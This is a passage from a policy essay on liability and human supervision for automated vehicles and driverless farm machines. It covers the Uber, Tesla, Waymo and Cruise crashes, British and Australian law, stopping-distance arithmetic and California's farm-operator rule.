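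Besides being unfair to the person, blaming a human operator can keep a faulty system in use, a point Chiodo and colleagues cite from Elish. They also cite research by Ben Green, who found that human oversight policies can legitimise flawed government algorithms while protecting the vendors and agencies behind them from accountability. If an investigation stops at the driver's carelessness, nobody has to ask why the software discarded a pedestrian's path.

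In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for the Tempe crash. The next year a grand jury indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced criminal charges, although the NTSB had also found fault with Uber.

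The operator doesn't completely fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because she had a real chance to prevent the death and was streaming a television show instead of watching the road. Prosecutors had good grounds to hold her responsible. The idea better explains why they held only her responsible. A prosecutor can easily match a distracted driver to an existing offence. But an organisation decided to suppress braking for a second and to give one person two people's work, and criminal law usually requires a particular person with a particular state of mind.

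Britain's new immunity wouldn't have protected Uber's safety driver, because it covers people in authorised cars that need no monitoring, and Uber had put her in the car to monitor it. London's robotaxi drivers would be in much the same legal position today.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court can divide blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla Model S, which was equipped with Autopilot, through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation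 and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

If Tesla's $42.6 million share represents a third of the responsibility, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. The driver took twice as much of the blame as Tesla, but Tesla still bore a substantial share, whereas in a perfect moral crumple zone it would have borne none.

The plaintiffs named three technologies that the car lacked. Geofencing would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera would have checked that he was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might have stopped the car. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations reply in their appeal brief, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), that none of these was industry custom in 2019. Florida law judges a product by what was possible when the company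 made it, and they say the plaintiffs identified no car of that year that would have prevented the crash.

They also point out that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. Because he controlled the speed himself, he had much more power over the outcome than one of Elish's operators who gets an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. This supports the jury's decision to put most of the responsibility on him.

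His recklessness doesn't settle whether Tesla was at fault, though. One of Florida's two tests for a defective product is whether it performs as safely as ordinary consumers would expect when used as intended or "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A driver looking for his phone while the software steers is easy to foresee. The other test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks.

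On that second test, the trade associations' argument is strongest for automatic braking. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the driver behind may run into it. Uber had a similar worry about false alarms in Tempe. But a camera that watches the driver doesn't create this risk, and neither does a limit on where Autopilot works. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. The technology was uncommon in 2019, but a manufacturer could buy or build it.

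In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would still leave Tesla owing about $170 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict.

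Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The jury's percentages of fault can't settle that point alone, because they divide responsibility for the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company could cause a small part of a loss through very bad conduct. It is up to the appeals court to decide whether Tesla's conduct met Florida's standard for punitive damages.

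### Can a company answer instead?

Many people want a human in charge so that someone can be held responsible if the vehicle kills somebody. A computer can't stand trial, and a company can divide a decision among so many employees that none of them feels responsible. A driver can lose her licence or go to prison, and it isn't obvious that anyone else will have as much to lose if the vehicle has no driver.

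Australia's National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms* (2024) argues that the law should put responsibility on whoever can keep the driving software safe throughout its life, which a user can't do. Under the proposed framework, a corporation would be responsible for the driving whenever the system is engaged. Users would still have duties, but would not be responsible for risks they can't control. A company can also correct a fault in every car it supports, whereas punishing a driver changes only that driver's behaviour, and perhaps that of a few others who hear about it.

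Compensation is the easiest part of liability to transfer from drivers to companies. Few drivers could pay anything like $129 million, and the British Act requires the companies behind self-driving cars to be of good financial standing. Deterrence is more disputed. The trade associations in the Tesla case call large awards an "innovation tax" that will make manufacturers abandon useful safety features. Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible, because a company that expects to pay for foreseeable inattention can either add a camera or withdraw the feature. Its choice will depend on how much the camera costs and how much customers value the feature.

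Britain can also suspend or withdraw a self-driving car's authorisation, much as it can take away a driver's licence. It can do this after a "traffic infraction", which a car commits if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence by a human driver. Nobody has to prove what such a driver would have been thinking. An authorisation can cover every car of the same type, so losing it is a more powerful penalty than a driver's ban, but officials may hesitate to use it once thousands of people depend on the cars.

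Punishment is the hardest part to replace because a company can't go to prison, but lawmakers can still hold individuals within it to account. Australia's proposal would give senior executives a personal duty of due diligence. The British Act allows the government to require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information it supplies. The Act would also create an offence of using a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight, punishable by up to life imprisonment if somebody dies. These duties fall on people who can influence the software or decide whether to send the cars out, which a supervisor in the driver's seat usually can't do.

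Britain's enforcement of corporate responsibility is incomplete. Its permit scheme for passenger services began in May without the section on civil sanctions for breaking the scheme's rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The government can refuse a permit, but it can't yet impose those sanctions on a company that misuses one. A company may also go out of business while its cars are still on the road, leaving nobody to correct their software. The Australian framework would require driving systems to be switched off once no company supports them.

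## City streets and farm fields as operating contexts

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act ties each authorisation to particular places and circumstances because they affect how safely a car drives itself. Place and circumstances also affect how much a human supervisor can do. A robotaxi and a driverless tractor can both kill someone, so they would rank close together on a scale of possible harm. But someone supervising the tractor in an otherwise empty field might have most of a minute to notice a person ahead and stop, while someone supervising the taxi might have less than a second.

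### Where a machine can work, and how it stops

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, which can include roads, speeds, weather, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city in any weather except snow. A farm machine's might be one surveyed field in daylight, with nobody inside the boundary.

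The domain is a designer's claim about where the software can operate, and it doesn't establish whether a person could supervise the machine there. A supervisor may have no time to act even on a street well inside a robotaxi's domain. Some conditions also depend on people, since somebody has to check that a field is empty and shut the gate to keep it that way. Outsiders can't always find out what a domain is. NHTSA asked Waymo this year for the domain of its cars in each area where they run, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answer.

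A vehicle that can't continue is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, the state with the least risk available, which may still be dangerous. Cruise (2024), a filing by General Motors' robotaxi company to a California regulator, includes the company's ranking of malfunctions by how well a car could still reach such a state. With a moderate fault, the car could pull over safely at the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving system, it would slow down and avoid high-risk places such as junctions. If it lost the whole system, it would stop in its lane. A worse fault could therefore leave the car in a more dangerous place, whereas a tractor in an empty field could stop almost anywhere with much the same risk.

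### Six features that change the person's job

The operating context is broader than the design domain because it includes whatever affects the supervisor as well as the software. The table shows how the six most important features differ between two extreme cases.

| Feature | What it changes for the person | Busy city street | Empty, fenced field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How far the machine travels while she responds | Often 30–50 km/h | Often a walking or jogging pace |
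| Warning time | Whether she can work out what is happening before she acts | Sometimes under a second | Up to a minute, if the crop is low |
| People nearby | How much she has to watch and predict | Many strangers | Nobody |
| Control of access | Whether anyone can keep people out of the way | Very little | A gate, a fence and instructions to staff |
| Communications | Whether a distant person sees a current picture and can send a command | Usually good | Often patchy |
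| Harm done by stopping | Whether the machine can stop whenever it is in doubt | Blocked traffic, or a crash from behind | Usually some lost working time |

In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf describe roads as "inherently social". A driver has to guess whether a pedestrian is about to cross or a parked car is about to pull out, which is hard for software but something people do well. A person's judgment can therefore add a lot on a busy street, but she often has too little time to use it. In an empty field she has plenty of time, but there are fewer intentions to judge.

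People also change their behaviour around machines, so controlling access takes more than a fence. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that staff on a restricted site where most vehicles drive themselves will get used to those vehicles, and that a visiting human driver will then be the unpredictable one. On a farm, that driver might be a contractor who drives into the field to look for the owner.

### How far a machine travels before it stops

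Suppose a supervisor needs a time $t$ to take over, during which the machine keeps its speed $v$, and the machine then brakes at a steady rate $a$. It stops after a distance

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If a person needs 2.7 seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres in that time and a farm machine at 8 km/h travels about 6. The speeds and the time are illustrative, though the time is close to the average in the takeover studies of car drivers.

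Braking widens the gap because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The table uses assumed decelerations of 7 m/s² for the car, braking hard on a dry road, and 3 m/s² for the farm machine on loose soil.

| | Farm machine at 8 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the takeover | 6.0 m | 37.5 m |
| Braking distance | 0.8 m | 13.8 m |
| Total | 6.8 m | 51.3 m |

The same quantities also give the time a supervisor has. If a person comes into view at a distance $D$, the supervisor must start braking within

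$$T = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

For a person 20 metres ahead, that is 0.4 seconds in the car and 8.6 seconds on the farm machine. Bloomfield and colleagues cite research that found 8 to 10 seconds enough for a driver to take over comfortably. So the farm machine's supervisor could probably look up from a message, understand what she sees and stop the machine in time, but the car's supervisor couldn't stop in time even if she was already watching the road.

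A machine that weighs several tonnes can crush a person even when it moves at walking pace. Its low speed mainly gives somebody more time to prevent that.

### Too fast for anyone in Michigan

Even at speeds well below 50 km/h, an emergency can also be too short for a supervisor to intervene. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and was now empty. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, a nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

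Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Losing that much speed at 7 m/s² takes about 0.7 seconds, so the whole emergency probably lasted little more than a second. With the usual delay from Waymo's American centres, sending a picture out and a command back would take about 0.3 seconds. The human-factors analysis in Cruise's filing puts a typical driver's reaction time to an expected hazard at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Even a remote agent watching only this car would almost certainly have been too late.

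The agent, in Novi, Michigan, was useful after the collision. She called 911, and later gave the stationary car directions to the kerb.

Waymo argues that the car did better than a person would have. Its model predicts that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, that impact would have had more than five times the energy. But the comparison leaves out how fast a careful driver would have been going there in the first place. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) notes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and investigators are examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

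A small reduction in speed might have been enough. If a car slows from 17 mph to 6 mph over some distance, then with the same steady braking it can stop completely within that distance from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, on a stretch with a 25-mph limit. At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped before hitting the child. This estimate is rough because the speeds are approximate and a slower car would have reached her at a slightly different moment. Still, whoever sets the car's speed limit for passing a school at half past eight can do more about this kind of emergency than someone monitoring the car when it happens.

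### When it is safe to stop

In an empty field, a machine can usually stop without causing much trouble. There is no traffic behind it, and the farmer loses some working time. Engineers can therefore program it to stop for anything it doesn't recognise, even if most of these objects turn out to be plastic sheets and fallen branches. The supervisor no longer has to catch a mistake as it happens. The machine stays stopped until she has time to look at a picture of it and decide whether it can go on.

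A car that stops and waits in traffic may be hit from behind or trap an ambulance, and in the San Francisco blackout waiting cars blocked whole junctions. Designers therefore want a car to get out of the way when something goes wrong. To move safely, the software has to detect what is around and underneath the car when it may already have misinterpreted something.

Cruise's software failed at this in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who had started crossing against the signal, and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash using Cruise's data, found that she landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her at about 18.6 mph. That was the last moment when braking could have prevented the contact. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her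 too.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after it first touched her, stood still for about a twentieth of a second, and then drove off with her underneath.

The Cruise car moved after the impact because its software had misjudged the collision. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg, so the software had the wrong position for her and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to respond to that kind of impact by pulling over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the software didn't register this because of an error in its map. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because one of its rear wheels was no longer turning in step with the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

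A person in the driver's seat might have helped here. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known she had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without finding out what it was. That conclusion applies most clearly to someone already driving. Someone supervising the software would have had 1.83 seconds between the impact and the car's second movement. That is less than the average takeover time, although braking late would still have shortened the drag.

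A remote assistant had almost no chance to intervene, because the car reached its final position 8.8 seconds after the impact. Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before remote assistance connected, according to a message that the technology blogger Luu transcribed.

The assistant would have had time if the car had stayed still until someone had looked at its cameras. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes new software that would have kept the car stationary after this collision, but it doesn't mention adding a human check. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. A supervisor who covered 30,000 miles a year would therefore encounter such a collision less than once every 300 years on average, so asking her to stay alert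 is a poor safeguard against it.

NHTSA (2023) warned in its recall notice that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Staying in a live traffic lane can also cause another crash, so a rule that the car must never move after a crash would be dangerous. A remote agent can decide when it is safe to move, as in Santa Monica, where NTSB found that the Waymo stopped in its lane, the child walked to the kerb, and the agent later told the car where to go.

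A driverless tractor that hits someone in a field doesn't face this conflict, because it has no traffic to clear. But its minimal risk condition must cover whatever it is pulling or powering, since a tractor that halts with its mower blades still turning isn't safe. Help may also take longer to arrive. Emergency dispatchers knew about the San Francisco crash within about two minutes, but there may be nobody nearby to see an accident in a field, in which case the machine or a distant supervisor has to raise the alarm.

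### Crowded orchards and quiet streets

The farm machine has looked easy to supervise so far because the field was empty and open. The next table uses the same formula with other places and sight distances, all invented. The farm machines brake at 3 m/s² and the road vehicles at 7 m/s².

| Setting | Speed | Distance at which a person comes into view | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
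| Machine in an open field | 8 km/h | 100 m | 45 seconds |
| Machine in an orchard, with a picker stepping out between trees | 8 km/h | 3 m | 1.0 second |
| Tractor on a public road, round a bend | 40 km/h | 50 m | 2.6 seconds |
| Car on a straight city road with a clear view | 50 km/h | 100 m | 6.2 seconds |
| Car passing parked vans in the same city | 50 km/h | 15 m | 0.1 seconds |
| Shuttle on a quiet, fixed urban route | 15 km/h | 30 m | 6.9 seconds |

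In this example, a supervisor has six times as long to respond on the clear city road as in the orchard, even though the car is going more than six times as fast. The orchard machine would have to slow to just under 4 km/h to give the supervisor 2.7 seconds. It might be simpler to keep the machine out of rows where people are picking, but that requires somebody to know which rows those are.

Children on a farm are less predictable than workers. A farmer can tell the pickers where the machine will be and expect most of them to remember. A child who lives on the farm may come to look at the machine because it is moving by itself, and may be short enough to be hidden by the crop. There may be no fence between the house and the field, so even if the machine is meant to operate only where there are no people, a child can walk in without anyone noticing.

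A tractor's operating context can change as soon as it drives through a gate onto a road, where it meets strangers, goes faster, and can block traffic if it stops. With a 2.7-second takeover and the same weak braking, a tractor at 40 km/h needs about 51 metres to stop, as much as the car at 50 km/h. It should brake better on tarmac than on loose soil, but even braking at 5 m/s² it would need 42 metres.

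Dust is a particular problem for remote supervision because it can obscure the camera images that both the software and the supervisor rely on. If dust hides a worker from the machine's cameras, a supervisor who sees the field only through those cameras can't notice the worker either. Someone standing at the edge of the field might still see the worker if the wind is blowing the dust away from them.

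With a poor signal, the picture may be out of date. At 8 km/h, a machine moves 2.2 metres during a one-second delay. That matters little in the open field, but in the orchard it is most of the distance to the picker. Engineers can make the machine stop whenever it loses contact, which is usually safe in a field. But if it stops ten times an hour, the farmer has a strong reason to switch that protection off.

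A quiet urban route has several of the features that make an open field easy. A slow shuttle might circle a business park inside a geofence, a virtual boundary it can't cross, on paths where it can stop without blocking an ambulance. Regular pedestrians would know it. Its supervisor could often respond in time, though she might still miss things because little happens. Bloomfield and colleagues add that engineers fix the hazards that safety drivers report, so the remaining ones tend to be hard for a person to spot.

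"Urban" and "agricultural" are therefore poor categories for deciding what a human should do, because each covers places where a supervisor has plenty of time to intervene and places where she has almost none. A regulator could base the rule on specific operating conditions instead. It might let a machine work with nobody on site if it stays below a set speed and inside a boundary someone has checked that day, stops for anything it doesn't recognise, and waits for a person to look before moving again. The permission would lapse when workers arrived to pick the crop or the tractor turned onto the road.

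## Human supervision of autonomous farm machines

California's rule accounts for hardly any of those conditions. It requires an operator at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine wherever employees are at work, whether the machine is a large tractor or a small robot moving between rows of lettuce. In Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*, Tim Bucher, whose company Agtonomy makes software for driverless farm machines, says that "in every other state, we operate freely". Growers, manufacturers and farmworkers' advocates have argued about the rule since 2018, and their dispute has revealed much of what people know and don't know about supervising these machines.

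### How a driverless tractor works a field

Monarch Tractor, a California manufacturer, petitioned the state in December 2021 to allow tractors with nobody at the controls. The state's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* lists the safeguards Monarch offered, which show roughly how such a machine works.

Somebody maps the edge of the working area, and the tractor's positioning system keeps it inside. Sensors locate people and obstacles around the tractor along its route. If they detect something in the way, the tractor stops and alerts an operator elsewhere on the site, who finds out what is there and decides whether to restart it. Monarch also offered emergency stop buttons on the sides and rear, and warning signs at every entrance.

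The operator, like a robotaxi's remote assistant, can help only with problems the machine detects. If the sensors miss a picker crouching in the row, the tractor doesn't stop or send an alert, and the operator may be at the far end of the farm.

Monarch proposed that the tractor come to a full stop before anyone got within 7 feet (2.1 metres) of it. This would be hard to achieve in a crowded orchard. If a picker steps out 3 metres ahead of a tractor that is moving at 8 km/h and can brake at 3 m/s², the tractor must start braking within about 0.02 seconds to stop in time. The 7-foot distance was also the same whatever the tractor was pulling, although a wide implement can stick out further than that. The petition gives no results for how well Monarch's tractors kept to the proposed distance.

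### Where the rules put the person

Regulators disagree mostly about where the operator has to be.

| Rule | Where the person must be | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 3441(b) | On the machine, with a narrow exception | Binding where employees are at work |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Anywhere, if she receives alerts and can stop the machine | Binding on manufacturers from January 2027 |
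| ISO 18497 (2018 edition) | Possibly on site to start the machine | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Western Australia's mining code, the model for Australian farms | Anywhere | Guidance that a court may consider |

California requires a moving machine to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* allows the operator to stand somewhere other than the driver's seat if she can reach the controls from there. She may get off only if the machine is furrow-guided, meaning the trench between the crop rows steers it. Even then, she must stay within 10 feet of the controls with a good view of the route and any employees nearby, and the machine may not exceed 2 mph. Some accounts, including The Mendocino Voice (2026), present the 10-foot and 2-mph limits as general conditions, which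 makes the rule sound more flexible than it is.

The rule dates from the 1970s, when crews often walked beside the harvester. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines. Cal/OSHA, the state agency that enforces it, clarified in 2024 that driverless machines may run if no workers are in the zone of danger.

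Outside Hopland, six robots work through 200 acres of vineyard at night, killing mildew with ultraviolet light. A person in the field still controls them. Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that this kind of work fits the current rule, because a field without employees isn't a "place of employment". Cal/OSHA has not confirmed her reading. A field without employees can still have other people in it, such as the farmer's children or a neighbour taking a short cut.

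*Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops* (Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues, 2021) reports that many EU countries have required a supervisor on site because the older Machinery Directive refers to a "driver in control". The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to replace the directive, expressly covers autonomous mobile machinery and allows a supervisor to work remotely without watching all the time. The machine must give the supervisor an accurate picture of what it is doing and warn of dangers that require intervention. The supervisor must be able to stop it or move it to a safe position, and it can't run while the supervision link is off. It must also work inside a protected enclosure or detect people and animals nearby.

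ISO 18497, an international standard for the design of automated farm machines, covers obstacle detection, alarms and maximum speed. The German version also restricts who can start the machine, for example to an operator on site, and requires the machine to shut down if it loses contact with the operator. But the Californian board's staff noted that the 2018 edition sets no specific benchmarks. A manufacturer could therefore follow it without proving that its tractor can detect a child at any particular distance. ISO published a revised edition in four parts in 2024.

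Australian grain growers and equipment makers chose to write a code of practice, modelled on Western Australia's code for driverless mining trucks. The mining code recommends keeping people away from the trucks and having a way to take manual control in an emergency, but it doesn't require a person on site. The comparison with mines has limits because, as Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues point out, mine owners control access carefully, whereas a farmer may find a stranger or a stray cow in the field.

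### What full-time supervision costs

Farmers already leave machines such as milking robots, grain dryers and irrigation systems to work alone, and get a phone message if something goes wrong. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues calculated what would happen if the law made farmers watch crop robots more closely. They modelled a grain farm in the English West Midlands, using data from Hands Free Hectare, a project at Harper Adams University that grew wheat and barley with autonomous machines.

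The model is a linear program that searches for the most profitable combination of crops, labour and machinery that the farm's land and available working hours allow. The researchers ran it for farms of 66, 159, 284 and 500 hectares, with three levels of supervision. In the first, somebody attends to the robots for 10 percent of the robots' time in the field. In the second, a supervisor has to be in the field throughout but can spend half her attention on other work, such as ordering supplies. In the third, the supervisor gives the robots her full attention. One person supervises all the robots on the farm, however many there are.

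With full supervision, the 66-hectare farm produced wheat at a higher cost than with conventional machines, while the 500-hectare farm still saved about £11 a tonne. Overall, the requirement almost eliminated the economic benefit for small and medium farms.

A simplified version of the labour cost shows why size matters so much. Let $h$ be the hours one robot needs per hectare, $n$ the number of robots working at once, $s$ the share of the time that somebody supervises them, $w$ her hourly wage and $y$ the yield in tonnes per hectare. The cost of supervision per tonne is

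$$c = \frac{s\,h\,w}{n\,y}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small robot needs 6 hours per hectare, the wage is £15 an hour and the yield is 8 tonnes per hectare. On a small farm with one robot, supervision costs about £1 a tonne if someone watches the robot for 10 percent of its working time, and about £11 if they watch it the whole time. On a larger farm where one person watches three robots the whole time, it costs just under £4, the same as a driver on a large tractor that needs only 2 hours per hectare. Under full supervision, the small farm therefore pays three times as much for labour as it would with the tractor, because its robot is slow and needs a person to itself.

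Small robots may compact the soil less than heavy tractors do. Even if that raised yields by 10 percent, fully supervised wheat would still cost £152 a tonne on the smallest farm and £109 on the largest. A supervision rule meant to protect workers could therefore push small farms to sell up or merge.

The assumption that one person can watch every robot doesn't fit California's rule, although Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues compare the two. An operator can't stand at the controls of three machines at once. In the formula, $n$ would always be 1, so a large farm would lose most of the labour saving and its advantage over a small farm.

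Fencing robots in would cost even more. A deer fence around a square 4-hectare field, with a gate, costs £9,070. For the 66-hectare farm, the total would be £136,050, more than tripling its investment in crop production. The cost per hectare falls as fields get bigger, because a square field with four times the area needs only twice as much fence. A mapped boundary is far cheaper and can keep the robot in, but it doesn't stop people from entering the field.

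The model shows how large a safety benefit the full-supervision rule would have to deliver to justify its cost. It doesn't count injuries, so it can't show whether the rule delivers that much.

The Harper Adams trials and Swedish research suggest that a farmer would choose far less supervision than continuous watching. Suppose a tractor works a ten-hour day and the farmer takes half an hour to reach it whenever it stops. Two stops a day waste one hour of machine time, which hardly justifies paying somebody to watch for ten hours. Ten stops waste five hours, and at harvest the farmer might well pay somebody to stay in the field. As the software improves and the tractor stops less often, the farmer will choose to supervise it less.

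But this calculation includes only the farmer's own losses. If the tractor hits a picker, the picker bears most of the harm. So when pickers are present, lawmakers have a reason to require more supervision than the farmer would choose, but they have hardly any reason to do so when nobody is there.

### Deaths, injuries and missing data

Farm work is dangerous with or without robots. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 18.6 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting in 2022, compared with 3.7 across all industries. That category includes loggers and fishing crews, so the rate doesn't measure the risk of driving a tractor. But removing the driver eliminates some risks, such as being crushed when a tractor rolls over or being exposed to pesticide while driving a sprayer.

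Pesticide spraying is the clearest case for removing the driver. At the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Public Meeting, Public Hearing, and Business Meeting* (2024), its chair, Joseph Alioto, observed that farms already clear everyone else from the area before they spray, so the driver is often the only person at risk. Requiring an operator there as a safety measure exposes that person to the pesticide.

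Kevin Bland, who represents construction employers, told the board that in his last three fatality cases, machines with a driver had struck people on foot. He thought driverless technology would probably have saved them. His cases show that having a driver does not always prevent such deaths, but not that sensors would have detected the victims.

Driverless tractors could reduce total deaths while increasing the danger to people on foot, such as pickers. Suppose that, over the same number of hours, ordinary tractors kill four drivers and one person on foot, and driverless tractors kill two people on foot. Three fewer people die, but people on foot are twice as likely to be killed. These numbers are invented because nobody has real ones. The committee that California set up to study the question found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports don't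 distinguish them from ordinary tractors.

The best safety record manufacturers could offer comes from mining. Nick Tindall of the Association of Equipment Manufacturers told the board that driverless mining trucks had covered more than 90 million miles without a reported incident. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* gives the distance as nine million. Whichever figure is right, the record is weak evidence about safety in a vineyard full of pickers, because mine owners keep people out of the trucks' path.

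Monarch's plan for proving its tractors safe also included too few test hours. It proposed up to 500 hours with an operator aboard and another 500 without one, with no accidents or close calls. By a standard statistical rule, if nothing goes wrong in $N$ hours, the true incident rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ per hour. After 1,000 hours without an incident, the tractor could still have one every 333 hours on average, which might mean several in a season.

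California granted Monarch an experimental variance, a temporary exemption for a trial, but Cal/OSHA dismissed the results because no workers had been in the fields when the tractors ran. David Harrison, a labour representative on the board, said that the data were inaccurate and that inspectors had trouble getting into the sites. Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025.

Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers argues that unions want data from Californian workplaces while the rule forbids the driverless operation that would produce them. He has a point, but there are two other ways to collect useful data. Eric Berg of Cal/OSHA pointed out that a farm can already run an autonomous tractor with a driver at the controls and record how it performs. A company could also test the sensors in an empty field with dummies, dust and mud, as car testers do on a closed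 course. These methods can't show how a real crew behaves around an unoccupied machine, but they could show whether the machine is safe enough to try.

Even a large trial could give misleading results if injured workers don't report what happened. Laura Stock, a board member, predicted in Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* that incidents would be "tremendously underreported", and said she would trust the data only if unions were involved. John Shutske, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, recommends that machines record near misses automatically, which would make the count depend less on what workers dare to report.

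### The case for an operator, and the growers' reply

Farmworkers' advocates argue mainly that sensors fail in ordinary farm conditions. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation told the board that dust and mud can block cameras, branches can damage them, and patchy mobile coverage could interfere with remote control. She doubts that experience from the Midwest applies to California, where farms use far more hand labour and crews often work fast, on uneven ground, close to machinery. She also wants employers to have a policy, with training and signs, for keeping workers out of areas where driverless machines operate.

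Mitch Steiger, who spoke for a union of education workers in support of the farmworkers, wants "a human being aboard" to take over when the machine fails. He had seen exhibitors at a farm show unable to get their driverless machines to work, and he distrusts companies' self-reported safety data.

An operator riding on the tractor could see a picker whom a muddy camera would miss, if she managed to stay alert for hours, but she could be hurt in a rollover. Her presence makes most sense when a crew is working around the tractor, because in an otherwise empty field she is the only worker it can hurt.

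Berg and Katten also fear that robots will set the pace of work. If a driverless cart moves along the row at a fixed speed, pickers may have to hurry to keep up, raising their risk of heat illness and strain injuries. Even a sensor that detects people perfectly won't prevent this. A driver might slow down for a tired crew, but only if her employer lets her, so a speed limit that the crew can lower would protect them more directly.

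Growers reply that the rule keeps workers in dangerous jobs and is inconsistent. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau calls it "an absurd situation" that similar machines can work without a rider in parks and on roadsides but not on farms. That inconsistency could equally be a reason to tighten the rules for parks, where there are more strangers and children. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables, says his staff love their autonomous tractors because the machines make the work easier.

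Jobs are part of the dispute too. *The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong* (Quinton, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis found that farm automation changes how people work instead of displacing them. This should reassure unions somewhat, but it weakens the growers' claim that robots will solve their labour shortage. If a farm still needs as many people, it benefits mainly because they can do different work.

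### California's options

The board has rejected two petitions to change the rule. The second, from Monarch, lost by four votes to three in June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). But in November 2024 the board set up a committee of growers, manufacturers, unions and academics.

Cal/OSHA's chief wanted the committee to start with machines under 500 pounds and 20 horsepower that move no faster than 2 mph. There is a physical reason for such limits, since a tractor and sprayer weighing 9,000 pounds and moving at 5 mph carry more than 100 times as much kinetic energy as the heaviest and fastest machine she would allow. But the limits would also exclude the Hopland robots, which weigh about 900 pounds each, a tenth as much as the tractor and sprayer. Alioto worried that the limits would allow too few machines for the committee to learn anything.

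Nola Kennedy, a board member who specialises in occupational health, preferred to begin with work that doesn't bring people near the machine, such as spraying and tilling. Her approach would allow a heavy tractor in an empty field, where it can do little harm, but not a harvester with a crew around it. It wouldn't produce the evidence the unions want about machines working near people, so a regulator would eventually need another trial with closer supervision.

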